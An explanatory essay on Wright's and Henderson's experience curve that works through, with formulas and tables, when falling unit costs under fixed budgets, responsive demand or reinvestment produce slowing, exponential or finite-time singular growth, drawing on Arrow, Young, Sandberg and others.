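# Henderson's law and the experience curve: does cost fall fast enough with cumulative output for progress to accelerate or become singular?

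## What Henderson's law says

Under Henderson's law, the cost of making one more unit of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20%, the 200th unit costs 20% less than the 100th, and the 400th costs 20% less than the 200th. Engineers and economists more often call the rule the experience curve or Wright's law.

The rule suggests a feedback loop in which making a product lowers its cost, the lower cost lets people buy more of it, and the extra production lowers the cost again. Whether progress then speeds up, holds steady or slows depends on how steeply cost falls and on what people do with the savings. If they spend a fixed sum on the product every year, the dividing line is a halving of cost with each doubling of cumulative output.

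### The formula

In symbols, the law is

c = c1 × N^(−a)

Here N is cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, and c is unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost of making one more. The first unit costs c1. The experience exponent, a, sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling N multiplies c by 2^(−a), whether N goes from one to two or from one million to two million. The resulting percentage fall in cost is the learning rate, L = 1 − 2^(−a). *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) uses these definitions and also the progress ratio, 2^(−a), the share of the cost that remains after a doubling. Older writers mostly quote the progress ratio, so their "80% curve" means a learning rate of 20%.

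Cost halves after 1/a doublings. The table converts between these measures and adds the cost of the thousandth unit when the first costs $1,000.

| Learning rate (L) | Experience exponent (a) | Doublings to halve cost (1/a) | Growth in N that halves cost | Cost of the 1,000th unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 6.6 | 96-fold | $350 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 3.1 | 8.6-fold | $108 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.8-fold | $29 |
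| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2-fold | $1 |

In the 20% row, the second unit costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. A thousand units is about 9.97 doublings, so the thousandth unit costs $1,000 × 0.8^9.97, or about $108. The cost first halves around the 9th unit, then again around the 74th, the 639th and the 5,500th. Although cost always falls 20% per doubling, each halving takes more than eight times as many units as the one before. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the whole history is a straight line with slope −a, which makes it easy to forget how much production the right-hand end requires.

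### Wright's aircraft

The formula comes from the aircraft industry. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, published *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*, the result of studies he had started in 1922 with two or three data points. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime bomber production, the mass production of cars and the dream of a family aeroplane apparently inspired him.

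Wright's 80% curve, with its exponent of 0.322, described direct labour only, although people often retell the finding as a 20% fall in the cost of an aircraft. Billon (1960) showed this in *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting* by going back to Wright's wording. The curve also described the average hours per aircraft over all those built so far, whereas a modern reader would expect the hours for the latest one. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of a cost guide from the US Government Accountability Office, explains this reading with an example in which the first ten units cost $100 each on average and, at a learning rate of 10%, the first twenty average $90.

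Averaging changes the height of the curve more than its steepness. If average hours per aircraft follow N^(−0.322), total hours follow N^(0.678), and the latest aircraft in a long run takes about 68% of the average. The average and the hours for the latest aircraft then both fall by 20% each time cumulative output doubles. James Crawford, who wrote manuals for the aircraft maker Lockheed, later fitted the same formula to individual units. His version is the one that matches c = c1 × N^(−a).

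The gap between labour and total cost matters more. Wright found that raw material costs fell by only about 5% per doubling, and that the cost of purchased parts, which contain more labour, fell somewhat faster. Overheads fell as well. But his curve for total cost was not one straight line: Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, reports that its slope changed at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th aircraft. (By Mishina's account Wright's data ran to fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in another, so the later breaks lay far beyond the aircraft he had data on.)

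There is a mathematical reason to expect such bends. Colasuonno repeats an argument from Harold Asher's 1956 study of airframe costs that total cost can follow a straight line on logarithmic scales only if all its components have the same slope. Suppose labour and materials each account for half the cost of the first unit, and fall by 20% and 5% per doubling. The total falls by 12.5% at the first doubling. After ten doublings, materials make up 85% of the remaining cost, and the next doubling cuts the total by only 7%.

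### Henderson's extension to all costs

Thirty years after Wright's paper, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that Bruce Henderson had founded, claimed that the regularity held for total cost after all. Henderson, in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, a short history from 1973, dates the name "experience curve" to 1966. BCG chose it to keep the idea apart from the learning curve, which applied only to direct labour. (Henderson put the usual fall in labour hours at 10 to 15% per doubling, less than Wright's 20%.)

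According to Henderson, the idea grew out of puzzles in client work. One client, in a process industry, had cut its costs for years but survived only as a marginal competitor. Henderson's explanation was that its larger rivals were further down the same curve. Then a study of television components found that costs were falling at very different rates for colour and monochrome parts, though the same workers made both in the same factory. A curve based on cumulative output would explain the difference if cumulative output was doubling more often for one kind of part than for the other.

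BCG compared semiconductor prices from the Electronic Industries Association, an American trade body, with the industry's accumulated volume. In one group of products, inflation-adjusted prices fell steadily by about 25% with each doubling of accumulated volume. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.42, which means prices halved every 2.4 doublings.

By 1968 BCG put the characteristic fall in cost at 20 to 30%, counting every expense of getting a product to its final user, including research, advertising, sales and overhead. Counting all these costs partly answers Asher's objection. Firms can trade one cost for another, for instance by buying machines to replace labour, and Henderson thought such substitution typical of progress down the curve. But substitution does not guarantee that total cost follows a straight line, so this has to be checked against data.

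Henderson was fairly careful in the 1968 essay. He called the idea a hypothesis and said the decline depends on competent managers looking for ways to force costs down. In a 1973 article, he wrote that the effect was so universal that its absence was "almost a warning of mismanagement or misunderstanding". That makes the law very hard to refute, because any product that fails to get cheaper counts as evidence against its managers. He also admitted in that article that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism.

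The formula is named both for Wright, the engineer who published it, and for Henderson, the consultant who extended it to all costs. "Henderson's law" is a label from business teaching, found for example in The Business Professor's *Experience Curve (Economics)*. According to Mishina, "learning curve", "experience curve" and "progress function" all refer to the same phenomenon, but the first stresses its process, the second its cause and the third its outcome. Whether Wright discovered it first is uncertain. Billon cites two writers who credit Leslie McDill, an officer at the US Army's McCook Field in the 1920s, but neither gives a source and McDill published nothing on it.

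Henderson offered the curve as a guide to business strategy. If cost depends on accumulated production, the firm with the largest market share gains experience fastest and can keep its costs lowest. BCG therefore advised clients to price new products low enough to dominate their market, and to defend their share while the market was growing quickly. This advice relies on a feedback loop between a firm's market share and its costs relative to its rivals', but Henderson was not forecasting runaway technological progress or a singularity.

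*The Experience Curve Delivers a Shock*, a chapter of *The Lords of Strategy*, calls the experience curve the most important single concept in launching corporate strategy as a discipline, but grants that its empirical basis was shaky in places. Henderson (1984), in *The Application and Misapplication of the Experience Curve*, acknowledged a "crisis of confidence" in the idea and blamed managers who had misapplied it. A 2013 BCG retrospective kept the 20 to 30% range as typical, although the figure for hard-disk drives was about 50% per doubling between 1980 and 2002.

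### Price and cost

The law is about costs, but the semiconductor evidence consisted of prices. Most later studies have the same weakness because firms rarely publish their costs. Henderson knew that prices and costs can move differently. A later instalment of his history, in BCG's series *Perspectives* (1974), describes two price patterns. In the steady pattern, which he illustrates with crushed limestone and integrated circuits, real prices fall in parallel with costs. In the two-phase pattern, which he saw in gas ranges and the plastic PVC, prices barely move for a long time and then drop much more sharply than in the steady pattern.

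Henderson attributed the break to competition. While the leading firm holds its price, its costs keep falling and its margin widens. This attracts entrants, who start with high costs but learn quickly because they grow quickly. Eventually an aggressive entrant, or a recession that leaves factories idle, sets off a fall in price that continues until margins are thin again.

A learning rate estimated from prices can therefore be badly wrong. Suppose cost falls by 20% per doubling throughout, and a firm that starts with a 10% margin holds its price at $100 for three doublings. Its cost drops from $90 to $46. If competition then restores the 10% margin over the next two doublings, the price has to fall to about $33, or 43% per doubling. The learning rate estimated from prices would be zero over the first three doublings and close to the halving line over the next two.

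Labour per unit can fall much more than price, as it did for Boeing's B-17 bomber. Mishina reports that direct labour per airframe fell by 89%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the US government paid fell by only 40%, from $242,200 for the first aircraft of the E version to $144,824 for the last of the G. Materials made up most of an aircraft's cost, and the later bombers were also better.

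### Experience, scale and time

The formula gives a learning rate of 27.9% when fitted to those B-17 hours. But monthly deliveries rose over the same period from 5 aircraft to a peak of 362, so the plant was operating at a much larger scale as well as gaining experience. Way and colleagues distinguish economies of scale, which depend on the current rate of production, from experience effects, which depend on everything produced to date. A bigger factory can spread the cost of setting up its machines over more units without anyone having learned anything. It loses that saving if output shrinks, whereas knowledge gained from making earlier units may remain.

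In most data, cumulative output and the yearly rate of output rise together, because one is the running total of the other, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. When Boeing cut back B-17 production in late 1944, hours per airframe climbed to 21,357 even though cumulative output was still growing, which a pure experience curve does not allow. Lost scale could explain the rise, but so could the disruption of converting the plant to a different bomber.

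Wright did not separate them. He credited the savings to more proficient workers, fewer changes to disturb them, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that let less skilled people do the job. Mishina points out that this list closely matches Adam Smith's account of why a pin factory gains from the division of labour, which is an argument about scale. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, groups Wright's reasons into three and finds that only one is unambiguously organisational learning. Thompson accepts that unit cost and cumulative output move together, and calls this one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but thinks there is too little direct evidence to interpret it as organisational learning.

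The other rival explanation is that cost falls with time. Engineers keep inventing even when a particular factory is idle, so cost might fall by a fixed percentage per year regardless of output. This is the general form of Moore's law, named after the trend in computer chips. Suppose cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g, so that N = N0 × e^(gt), where N0 is the total at the start and t is time in years. The experience curve then implies that cost falls as e^(−agt), which is also a constant percentage per year. The two laws can therefore be distinguished only when the growth rate of output changes.

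BCG's 1968 essay already contains part of this arithmetic. If a product's output stops growing, the annual fall in cost shrinks toward zero, because each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as long as the last. If cumulative output grows by a constant percentage, cost falls by about the same percentage each year. At a learning rate of 20%, for example, growth of 10% a year lowers cost by 3% a year. In the essay, BCG takes the product's growth rate as given and does not consider whether cheaper production might raise it.

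### Exponential, accelerating and singular growth

If cheaper production does raise the growth rate, the resulting growth can be exponential or faster. Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by a constant percentage each year, so its doubling time is constant. At 7% a year, it doubles about every ten years. Growth is accelerating, or faster than exponential, when the percentage itself rises and the doubling times shorten. If they shorten quickly enough, the quantity reaches a finite-time singularity, meaning that the equation gives infinity at a definite date. For example, if the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. If the doublings instead take 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 years (ten divided by one, two, three, four and so on), the doubling times also keep shrinking, but their sum grows without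 limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date. Real output can't be infinite, so when an equation has a singularity, some resource must run out or some assumption must fail before that date.

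## How fast cost must fall for growth to be exponential or singular

Whether growth slows down, stays exponential or runs to infinity depends on how strongly a quantity's growth responds to its own size. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares growth models from economics, demography and futurism, and several of them come down to one equation:

X' = gX^φ

In the equation X' = gX^φ, X is whatever grows, X' is its increase per year, g is a positive constant and φ sets the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, gX^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, X keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. If φ equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the rate rises with X, and X reaches infinity at a finite date.

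Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, give the full solution. Starting from X0 at time zero, for any φ other than 1,

X = [X0^(1−φ) + (1−φ)gt]^(1/(1−φ))

When φ is above 1, the bracket shrinks with time and hits zero at t = X0^(1−φ)/((φ−1)g), which is the date of the singularity. Real growth need not follow the equation exactly for this to matter. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, show that if growth is at least as fast as gX^φ with φ above 1, the quantity diverges by that date at the latest. If φ is at most 1 and g stays bounded, it never does. (Their X is the capability of an AI system, but the mathematics is the same for anything that grows.)

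Sandberg does not apply the equation to the experience curve. Doing so also requires working out how many units people make each year once the cost has fallen.

### A fixed yearly budget

Suppose buyers spend the same inflation-adjusted sum, B, on a product every year. They get B/c units a year, and because c = c1 × N^(−a), cumulative output grows at

dN/dt = (B/c1) × N^a

This is Sandberg's equation with N in place of X and the experience exponent a in place of φ. The dividing line is therefore a = 1, where cost halves with each doubling of cumulative output.

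Each doubling of cumulative output N requires twice as many new units as the doubling before it. If unit cost halves with each doubling, a fixed budget buys units twice as fast, so each doubling takes as long as the last. If cost falls by only 20%, the budget buys units 1.25 times as fast, and each doubling takes 2/1.25 = 1.6 times as long as the last. In general, each doubling takes 2 × (1 − L) times as long as the one before, where L is the fraction by which cost falls per doubling.

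To get dates, write N0 and c0 for today's cumulative output and unit cost, and let T = N0c0/B. This is the number of years the budget would need to double cumulative output if cost stayed where it is. Moving all the N terms to one side and integrating gives

N/N0 = [1 + (1−a)t/T]^(1/(1−a)) if a is not 1

N/N0 = e^(t/T) if a = 1

The table uses T = 1 year, which describes a young product whose yearly output equals all its previous output. For an older product with T = 20 years, every date would be twenty times as far away.

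| Years from now | L = 20% (a = 0.32): growth in N | Cost, % of today's | L = 50% (a = 1): growth in N | Cost, % of today's | L = 56% (a = 1.2): growth in N | Cost, % of today's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1-fold | 78% | 2.7-fold | 37% | 3.1-fold | 26% |
| 2 | 3.5-fold | 67% | 7.4-fold | 14% | 12.9-fold | 4.7% |
| 4 | 6.9-fold | 54% | 55-fold | 1.8% | 3,125-fold | 0.006% |
| 10 | 21-fold | 38% | 22,026-fold | 0.005% | infinite in year 5 | – |

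For a = 1.2 the bracket is 1 − 0.2t, which reaches zero after five years. In general, the singularity occurs at time T/(a−1), so it is far off when a is only slightly above 1. For a = 1.01 it occurs after a hundred years.

At a learning rate of 20%, cumulative output grows roughly as t^1.47, and cost falls more and more slowly. Its percentage rate of decline is a/(T + (1−a)t), which is 32% a year at the start, 4.1% after ten years and 0.9% after fifty. (These rates are continuously compounded, so 32% held for a full year would lower cost by a little over 27%.) The first halving of cost takes 4.9 years, the second 21 and the third 90. Each doubling of cumulative output still cuts cost by 20%, and progress slows only because a constant budget takes longer to pay for each doubling.

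### Growing budgets and responsive buyers

Now let the budget grow at a constant rate g. If a is below 1, growth settles at a steady pace, and simple bookkeeping gives that pace. Call the eventual growth rate of cumulative output n. Cost then falls at the rate an. The number of units bought per year grows at g, from the bigger budget, plus an, from the lower cost. In steady growth, yearly output and cumulative output grow at the same rate, so

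n = g + an, which means n = g/(1−a)

and cost falls at ag/(1−a) a year. For a budget growing at 10% a year, that is 1.8% a year at a learning rate of 10%, 4.7% at 20% and 10.6% at 30%. The division by 1 − a captures the feedback loop: cheaper units add to purchases, which make units cheaper still, but each round is smaller than the last. Hakenes and Irmen derive the same steady rate for the growth of knowledge and credit it to the economist Charles Jones, whose model has a growing population where this one has a growing budget.

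At a = 1 the rounds no longer shrink, and cumulative output becomes doubly exponential, meaning that its percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. With T = 1 year and a budget growing at 10% a year, N rises 29-million-fold in ten years, compared with 22,026-fold when the budget is fixed. N still remains finite at every date. When a is above 1, the singularity comes sooner than with a fixed budget. At a = 1.2, for example, it moves from year five to about year four.

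Under a fixed budget, cost falls exponentially only if a is exactly 1, but when the budget grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially for every a between 0 and 1. This answers a complaint that the economist Robert Solow made about growth theory, which Hakenes and Irmen take up. He objected that exponential growth seems to require an exponent of exactly 1, which nothing guarantees. The result also means that a long record of steady percentage declines in cost is no evidence that a is near 1, because the declines may reflect steadily rising spending.

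Buyers may also respond to the lower price by spending more. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which purchases rise when price falls by one percent. A fixed budget corresponds to ε = 1, since purchases then rise just enough to keep spending constant. With any other constant elasticity, and with price in step with cost, yearly purchases are proportional to c^(−ε), and therefore

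dN/dt is proportional to N^(aε)

The threshold is now aε = 1. At a learning rate of 20%, ε must exceed 3.1, the number of times cumulative output must double to halve cost.

Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, combines this response with demand that grows at a rate z for reasons unrelated to price, such as rising incomes. If experience is the only thing that lowers cost, his formula reduces to a cost decline of az/(1−aε) a year. With z at 10% and a learning rate of 20%, an elasticity of 1 gives the familiar 4.7%, an elasticity of 2 gives 9% and an elasticity of 3 gives 94%. The last figure is so large because aε is then 0.97, and the formula has no finite value at 1. (Nordhaus treats an elasticity of 4 as the border, which fits the exponent of 0.25 in his numerical example, although the printed inequality points the wrong way.)

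An elasticity above 3.1 is hard to sustain because each 20% price cut must at least double yearly purchases, which raises spending on the product by at least 60%. At that minimum rate, buyers would be spending 110 times as much after ten doublings of cumulative output. A product that began with a thousandth of all spending would account for all of it after about fifteen doublings, unless total income had grown. Demand alone can therefore produce temporary acceleration in a small market, but the acceleration can continue indefinitely only if the product helps generate the resources that pay for more of it.

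### Reinvesting the output

Suppose every unit ever made still works, and each contributes resources worth k dollars a year to making more units. Robots that build robots would be an example. The yearly budget is then kN instead of a constant, and

dN/dt = kN/c = (k/c1) × N^(1+a)

The exponent is 1 + a, so any positive a puts growth above the threshold. With a = 0, growth would be exponential, because twice as many units would make new ones twice as fast. If cost also falls, doubling the number of units more than doubles the rate at which they make new ones.

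The date of the singularity follows from adding up doubling times. A doubling of N needs twice as many new units as the previous doubling, but twice as many producers are at work, so these two effects cancel. What remains is the fall in cost, and each doubling takes (1 − L) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes D years, all of them together take

D + D(1−L) + D(1−L)² + … = D/L

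If the first doubling takes one year and the learning rate is 20%, successive doublings take 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 years and so on, for a total of five years. The solution from calculus, N/N0 = (1 − Lt/D)^(−1/a), also becomes infinite at t = D/L, which is five years here.

Partial reinvestment delays the singularity but does not prevent it. If owners reinvest a constant tenth of what the units yield and consume the rest, k is a tenth as large and every date is ten times as far away, but the exponent is still 1 + a. Wear also delays the singularity, and can prevent it only if the original units wear out faster than they can replace themselves.

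Although any positive a gives a singularity, a small a barely speeds up growth at first. With a learning rate of 1% and a first doubling of one year, the formula gives a singularity after a hundred years. Yet the first ten doublings take 9.6 years, compared with ten under exponential growth, a difference too small to detect in realistic data. Since doubling time is proportional to cost, it halves only when cost halves, which takes 69 doublings at this learning rate. By then cumulative output N would have risen by a factor of about 6 × 10^20. At a learning rate of 20%, the doubling time halves after 3.1 doublings, when N has grown less than ninefold. For a real product, the size of a matters because it determines whether growth speeds up appreciably before it meets some limit.

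Fixed budgets and full reinvestment are the ends of a range. Let the resources available for production rise as N^h. Dividing by the unit cost gives

dN/dt is proportional to N^(a+h)

and the threshold is a + h = 1. A fixed budget has h = 0 and full reinvestment has h = 1. Values in between arise naturally, for instance when each additional unit earns less than the last because buyers have already met their most urgent needs. At a learning rate of 20%, h must exceed 0.68, which means that each doubling of cumulative output has to bring at least 60% more resources. If h is 0.5, the learning rate has to exceed 29%. If h is 0.9, 7% is enough. The result for responsive buyers fits the same rule, because spending then rises as N^(a(ε−1)), and adding a to that exponent gives aε.

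*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives a condition of the same form for a whole economy. In its model, output depends on productivity and on capital raised to a power β, and the economy invests in both. Growth is faster than exponential when β plus the long-run return to research effort exceeds 1. The return to research corresponds to a, and β to h. With a return of about 0.32, based on estimates for the United States, β has to exceed 0.68. A 20% experience curve gives the same numbers by coincidence. Whether the research version of the threshold holds for AI is a separate empirical question.

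### Floors and delays

All these results assume that cost keeps falling by the same percentage with every doubling. Suppose instead that some part of the cost, f, can't fall at all, perhaps because each unit needs a certain amount of energy or raw material at a fixed price:

c = f + (c0 − f) × (N/N0)^(−a)

As N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and c approaches f. Under full reinvestment, dN/dt then approaches (k/f) × N, which is exponential growth. The percentage growth rate starts at k/c0 and rises until it levels off at k/f. If the floor is a tenth of today's cost, the growth rate rises tenfold, so a doubling time that began at about a year would settle at five or six weeks. The floor prevents a singularity, but growth still accelerates a great deal first. Under a fixed budget, the same floor limits growth more severely. Yearly output levels off at B/f, so cumulative output ends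 up growing linearly, even if a was above 1 at the start.

A cost component that falls slowly doesn't rule out a singularity, as a floor would. If raw materials came to dominate total cost, as in the earlier aircraft example, a would fall toward their exponent of about 0.07, but under full reinvestment 1 + a would still be above 1. The formula would still give a singularity, but much later and after many more doublings.

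Delays can also prevent a singularity. The derivation assumes that a new unit contributes to production as soon as it exists, but factories take time to build and children take time to grow up. Sandberg describes a model of world population by Sergey Kapitza in which accounting for the finite pace of human reproduction removes the singularity. A reinvested product also avoids the singularity when a is below 1 if each unit needs some minimum time before it becomes productive. During any interval of that length, only units that existed at its start can produce, so output stays finite. Growth may still accelerate from one interval to the next.

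### Cost that falls with time

Under the general form of Moore's law, unit cost falls exponentially with time, c = c0 × e^(−mt), where m is the yearly rate of decline. A fixed budget then buys a number of units that grows at the rate m, and cumulative output eventually grows exponentially at the same rate. Reinvestment makes output doubly exponential, because each unit helps build more units while their cost falls with time. Neither output nor cost reaches a singularity, because extra output doesn't make cost fall faster.

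The two laws give the same forecasts while cumulative output grows exponentially, a point that *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) credits to Sahal (1979). Under reinvestment, however, their forecasts diverge quickly. The product discussed earlier, with a first doubling of one year and a learning rate of 20%, has a cost that initially falls at 20% a year. If experience causes the fall, N doubles in the first year. If cost keeps falling at 20% a year regardless of output, N grows by a factor of 1.99. The factors are 148 and 45, respectively, after four years, and about 189,000 and 176 after 4.9 years.

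The calendar version can become singular if the rate of decline itself rises with progress. Sandberg describes such a model, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, but the doubling time is inversely proportional to the size of the computer science community. That community includes machines bought with a constant yearly budget. As machines are added, the price of computing falls faster, so the same budget buys still more of them. The model reaches a singularity in finite time, and cutting the budget a hundredfold delays it only from a little under five years after the start to a little over 21.

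In the model that Sandberg attributes to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, growth is doubly exponential but not singular. Knowledge and technology reinforce each other, while the resources for computation grow exponentially on their own. Sandberg objects that those resources ought to respond to knowledge as well, since knowledge makes the economy richer. Any such positive feedback would produce a singularity. Growth can still be faster than exponential without being singular. One of Sandberg's examples is X' = (1 + log X) × X, which gives X = exp(e^t − 1), finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm makes X diverge in finite time.

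### What a mathematical singularity means

Following Solow, Hakenes and Irmen think an equation that gives infinite knowledge in finite time is implausible, because income depends on knowledge and income per person would also become infinite by some definite year. They also require that knowledge shrink toward zero going back in time without reaching zero at a finite date. In the basic equation, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite future date if the exponent φ is above 1, and was zero at a finite past date if φ is below 1. Only φ = 1, which gives exponential growth, avoids both problems. Once they let population grow exponentially, even φ = 1 fails, because some knowledge would have existed before there were any people. A plausible history then requires φ below 1 and one exact starting level of knowledge.

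Sandberg replies that nobody should expect an abstract model to hold for all time. An equation can describe the past and the near future well but stop applying before its singularity. Sandberg compares this to gravity. Newton's and Einstein's theories both contain singularities, and physicists take these as points where the theory stops applying, without rejecting what it implies elsewhere. On this view, we should judge a growth model by how well it fits observed growth.

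Sandberg seems to have the stronger argument, at least for experience curves. The test for the past is unconvincing when N counts units of a product, because products have launch dates. With a fixed budget, a learning rate of 20% and T = 1 year, the formula puts cumulative output at zero about a year and a half ago, which would be absurd for human knowledge but is plausible for a product. The test for the future shows only that the equation must fail before the singularity. It doesn't show how much growth comes first.

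The predicted date of a singularity in world population has already passed. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) recounts how the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve in 1960 to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity in late 2026. Growth on such a curve is roughly proportional to the square of the population, so φ is about 2. The stated margin of error was five and a half years either way, and the exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke about von Foerster's birthday. The fitted curve gave more than 25 billion people by 2020, but the actual population on the predicted day was somewhat above 8 billion.

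The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's projections were relatively accurate through the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. Sandberg dates the departure to 1970. Both can be right if the growth rate stopped rising around 1970 and the total population took another two decades to fall noticeably below the curve. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the projections failed because the model did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Von Foerster himself doesn't seem to have expected population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the discussion in the 1960 paper as suggesting that social, biological or ecological limits would keep population within bounds.

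A singularity date is therefore best read as the latest date by which the model must fail, and it may fail decades earlier. The mathematics doesn't determine what will make it fail. Johansen and Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, treat a singularity as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, like water turning to steam, but accelerating population growth ended gradually, as birth rates declined over decades. Rein Taagepera's model of population, technology and resources, also in Sandberg's overview, starts out on a path toward a singularity. Population then levels off and probably declines if resources run short first, but growth turns doubly exponential if population becomes large while resources remain.

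The acceleration can matter even if physical limits eventually stop it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that humans use about 0.01% of the energy that reaches Earth, which leaves room for a ten-thousandfold increase. Suppose the cumulative output of the reinvested product could grow by the same factor, with a first doubling of one year and a learning rate of 20%. That growth is 13.3 doublings, which would take 4.7 years under the formula, compared with five years to reach the singularity. Cumulative output would by then be doubling every 19 days. A cost floor or a shortage of some input could stop the process much sooner.

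## The view that progress from experience slows down

With a fixed budget and a learning rate below 50%, progress slows even if every doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by the same percentage. Some economists and engineers doubt that the percentage stays the same. They think producers who make the same thing in the same way find most of the possible improvements fairly early, and each doubling then cuts cost by a smaller percentage. On this view, producers need something new, such as a different machine or an invention, to keep learning.

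Psychologists saw large early gains in individual skill long before Wright plotted the cost of aircraft. Jovanovic (1995) describes an 1899 study in which Bryan and Harter followed people learning to send and receive Morse code. After ten months, the operators were four or five times as productive as in their first month. Another ten months could hardly have made them four or five times faster again, because nobody can tap a key that fast.

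### Arrow's new problems

The economist Kenneth Arrow built a theory of growth on learning of this kind in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). In that paper he objected to treating technical progress as a trend that continues with time, and called such projections "a confession of ignorance". Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, writes that Arrow reviewed the existing theories of learning and concluded that people learn by solving new problems. Repeating the same task helps at first, but with sharply diminishing returns, so performance can keep improving only if the problems keep changing.

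Wright's aircraft data seem to contradict this, because labour hours per plane kept falling as factories built more of the same. Arrow kept Wright's formula but measured experience by cumulative gross investment, roughly the total of all machines ever built, instead of cumulative output. His reason, which Groth quotes in the lecture notes *Learning by investing* (2016), was that each new machine changes the conditions of work, so that "learning is taking place with continually new stimuli".

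In Arrow's model, machines are numbered in the order they are built. Levhari (1971) explains in *Extensions of Arrow's "Learning by Doing"* that each machine needs a fixed amount of labour, which depends on its number. With an exponent of 1/3, close to Wright's 0.322, the 1,000th machine needs a tenth as much labour as the first, and the 8,000th needs a twentieth. A machine never improves once it is running, so learning stops if firms stop building machines, however much the existing ones produce. BCG later observed something similar in business, where costs did not fall as expected at firms that limited investment by demanding a high return on it.

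In Groth's simplified version of the model, the level of technology rises as K^a, where K is the economy's capital stock. If the labour force grows at a rate g, output per head eventually grows at ag/(1−a) a year. This is the same formula as for the yearly fall in cost under a growing budget, with the labour force in place of the budget. With a = 1/3 and a labour force that grows by 1% a year, output per head eventually rises by 0.5% a year. If the labour force stops growing, growth in output per head gradually falls to zero. Greater saving makes people richer but doesn't change the eventual growth rate.

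The slowdown in Arrow's model depends on human labour remaining necessary, an assumption that people who expect progress to accelerate often reject. Doubling the machines without adding workers less than doubles output, unless a is at least 1. In the earlier reinvestment model, the units made more units by themselves, so any positive exponent led to a singularity.

The value of *a* for a whole economy is uncertain. Groth, in *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing* (2016), starts from exponents of up to about 1/3 in shipbuilding and aircraft, and assumes that the spread of knowledge between firms and industries adds at most as much again. The upper limit is then about 2/3, at which 1% growth in the labour force would give 2% growth in output per head. Groth calls this estimate very tentative, and it rests on a handful of industries. Still, the exponent would have to be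 well above 2/3 for growth in his version to become explosive.

One of Arrow's own examples fits his model rather badly. The Horndal iron works in Sweden made no new investment for 15 years, yet its output per worker-hour rose by close to 2% a year, or about 35% over the whole period. People evidently can learn without new machines. The average doesn't show whether the gains were shrinking by the end, though Groth reports that improvement within a single production line tends to gradually stop. Solow (1997), in *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'*, later treated continuous improvement, which lowers labour requirements fairly smoothly, separately from the occasional innovations that add to it.

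### Inventions with finite potential

In Arrow's formula, learning has diminishing returns but never stops, and a growing population is enough to keep technology advancing. Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, points to long periods of history when population grew but technology did not keep advancing. China made extraordinary technical progress until the thirteenth century, but over the next 600 years its technology stagnated almost completely while its population grew enormously. This counts against the idea that production experience and more people are sufficient for progress, though it doesn't prove that learning has a limit, because war or government policy might also explain the stagnation.

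Young proposes that every process has a physical limit, and that experience only brings producers closer to it. The factory evidence he cites is suggestive but mixed. In data on British steel rails, Head (1991) found no statistically significant learning in the last 25 of 50 years. Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991) also found a significant slowdown. But when Levhari and Sheshinski (1973) fitted a curve with shrinking gains, it matched their data only as well as the usual formula. A straight line and a gently bending one are hard to tell apart until cumulative output has doubled many times.

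In Young's model, all products, including those not yet invented, are ordered by sophistication, and labour is the only input. More sophisticated products eventually need less labour to provide a given benefit to consumers, but a new product is at first inferior to established ones. For example, a product that will eventually need half as much labour as the best fully developed product needs twice as much as that product today. Experience gradually removes this disadvantage, and lessons from one product carry over to others. Once a product's labour requirement reaches its minimum, making more of it adds no knowledge.

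Lasting growth then requires both learning and invention. Producers eventually exhaust the potential of the products they have, so they need new ones. They also need to keep learning, because otherwise each new invention is further beyond what people know how to make, until new inventions are too expensive to sell.

The size of the market and the cost of research determine whether invention or learning limits growth. In a small market, a patent earns too little to pay for the research, so nobody invents and growth stops, no matter how quickly workers learn. In a very large market, research is so profitable that firms invent products faster than workers learn to make them cheaply. The newest products then cost so much to make that profits fall, and invention slows to the pace of learning. In that case, a research subsidy has no effect on long-run growth. Between these extremes, policies that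 encourage either invention or learning can change the growth rate.

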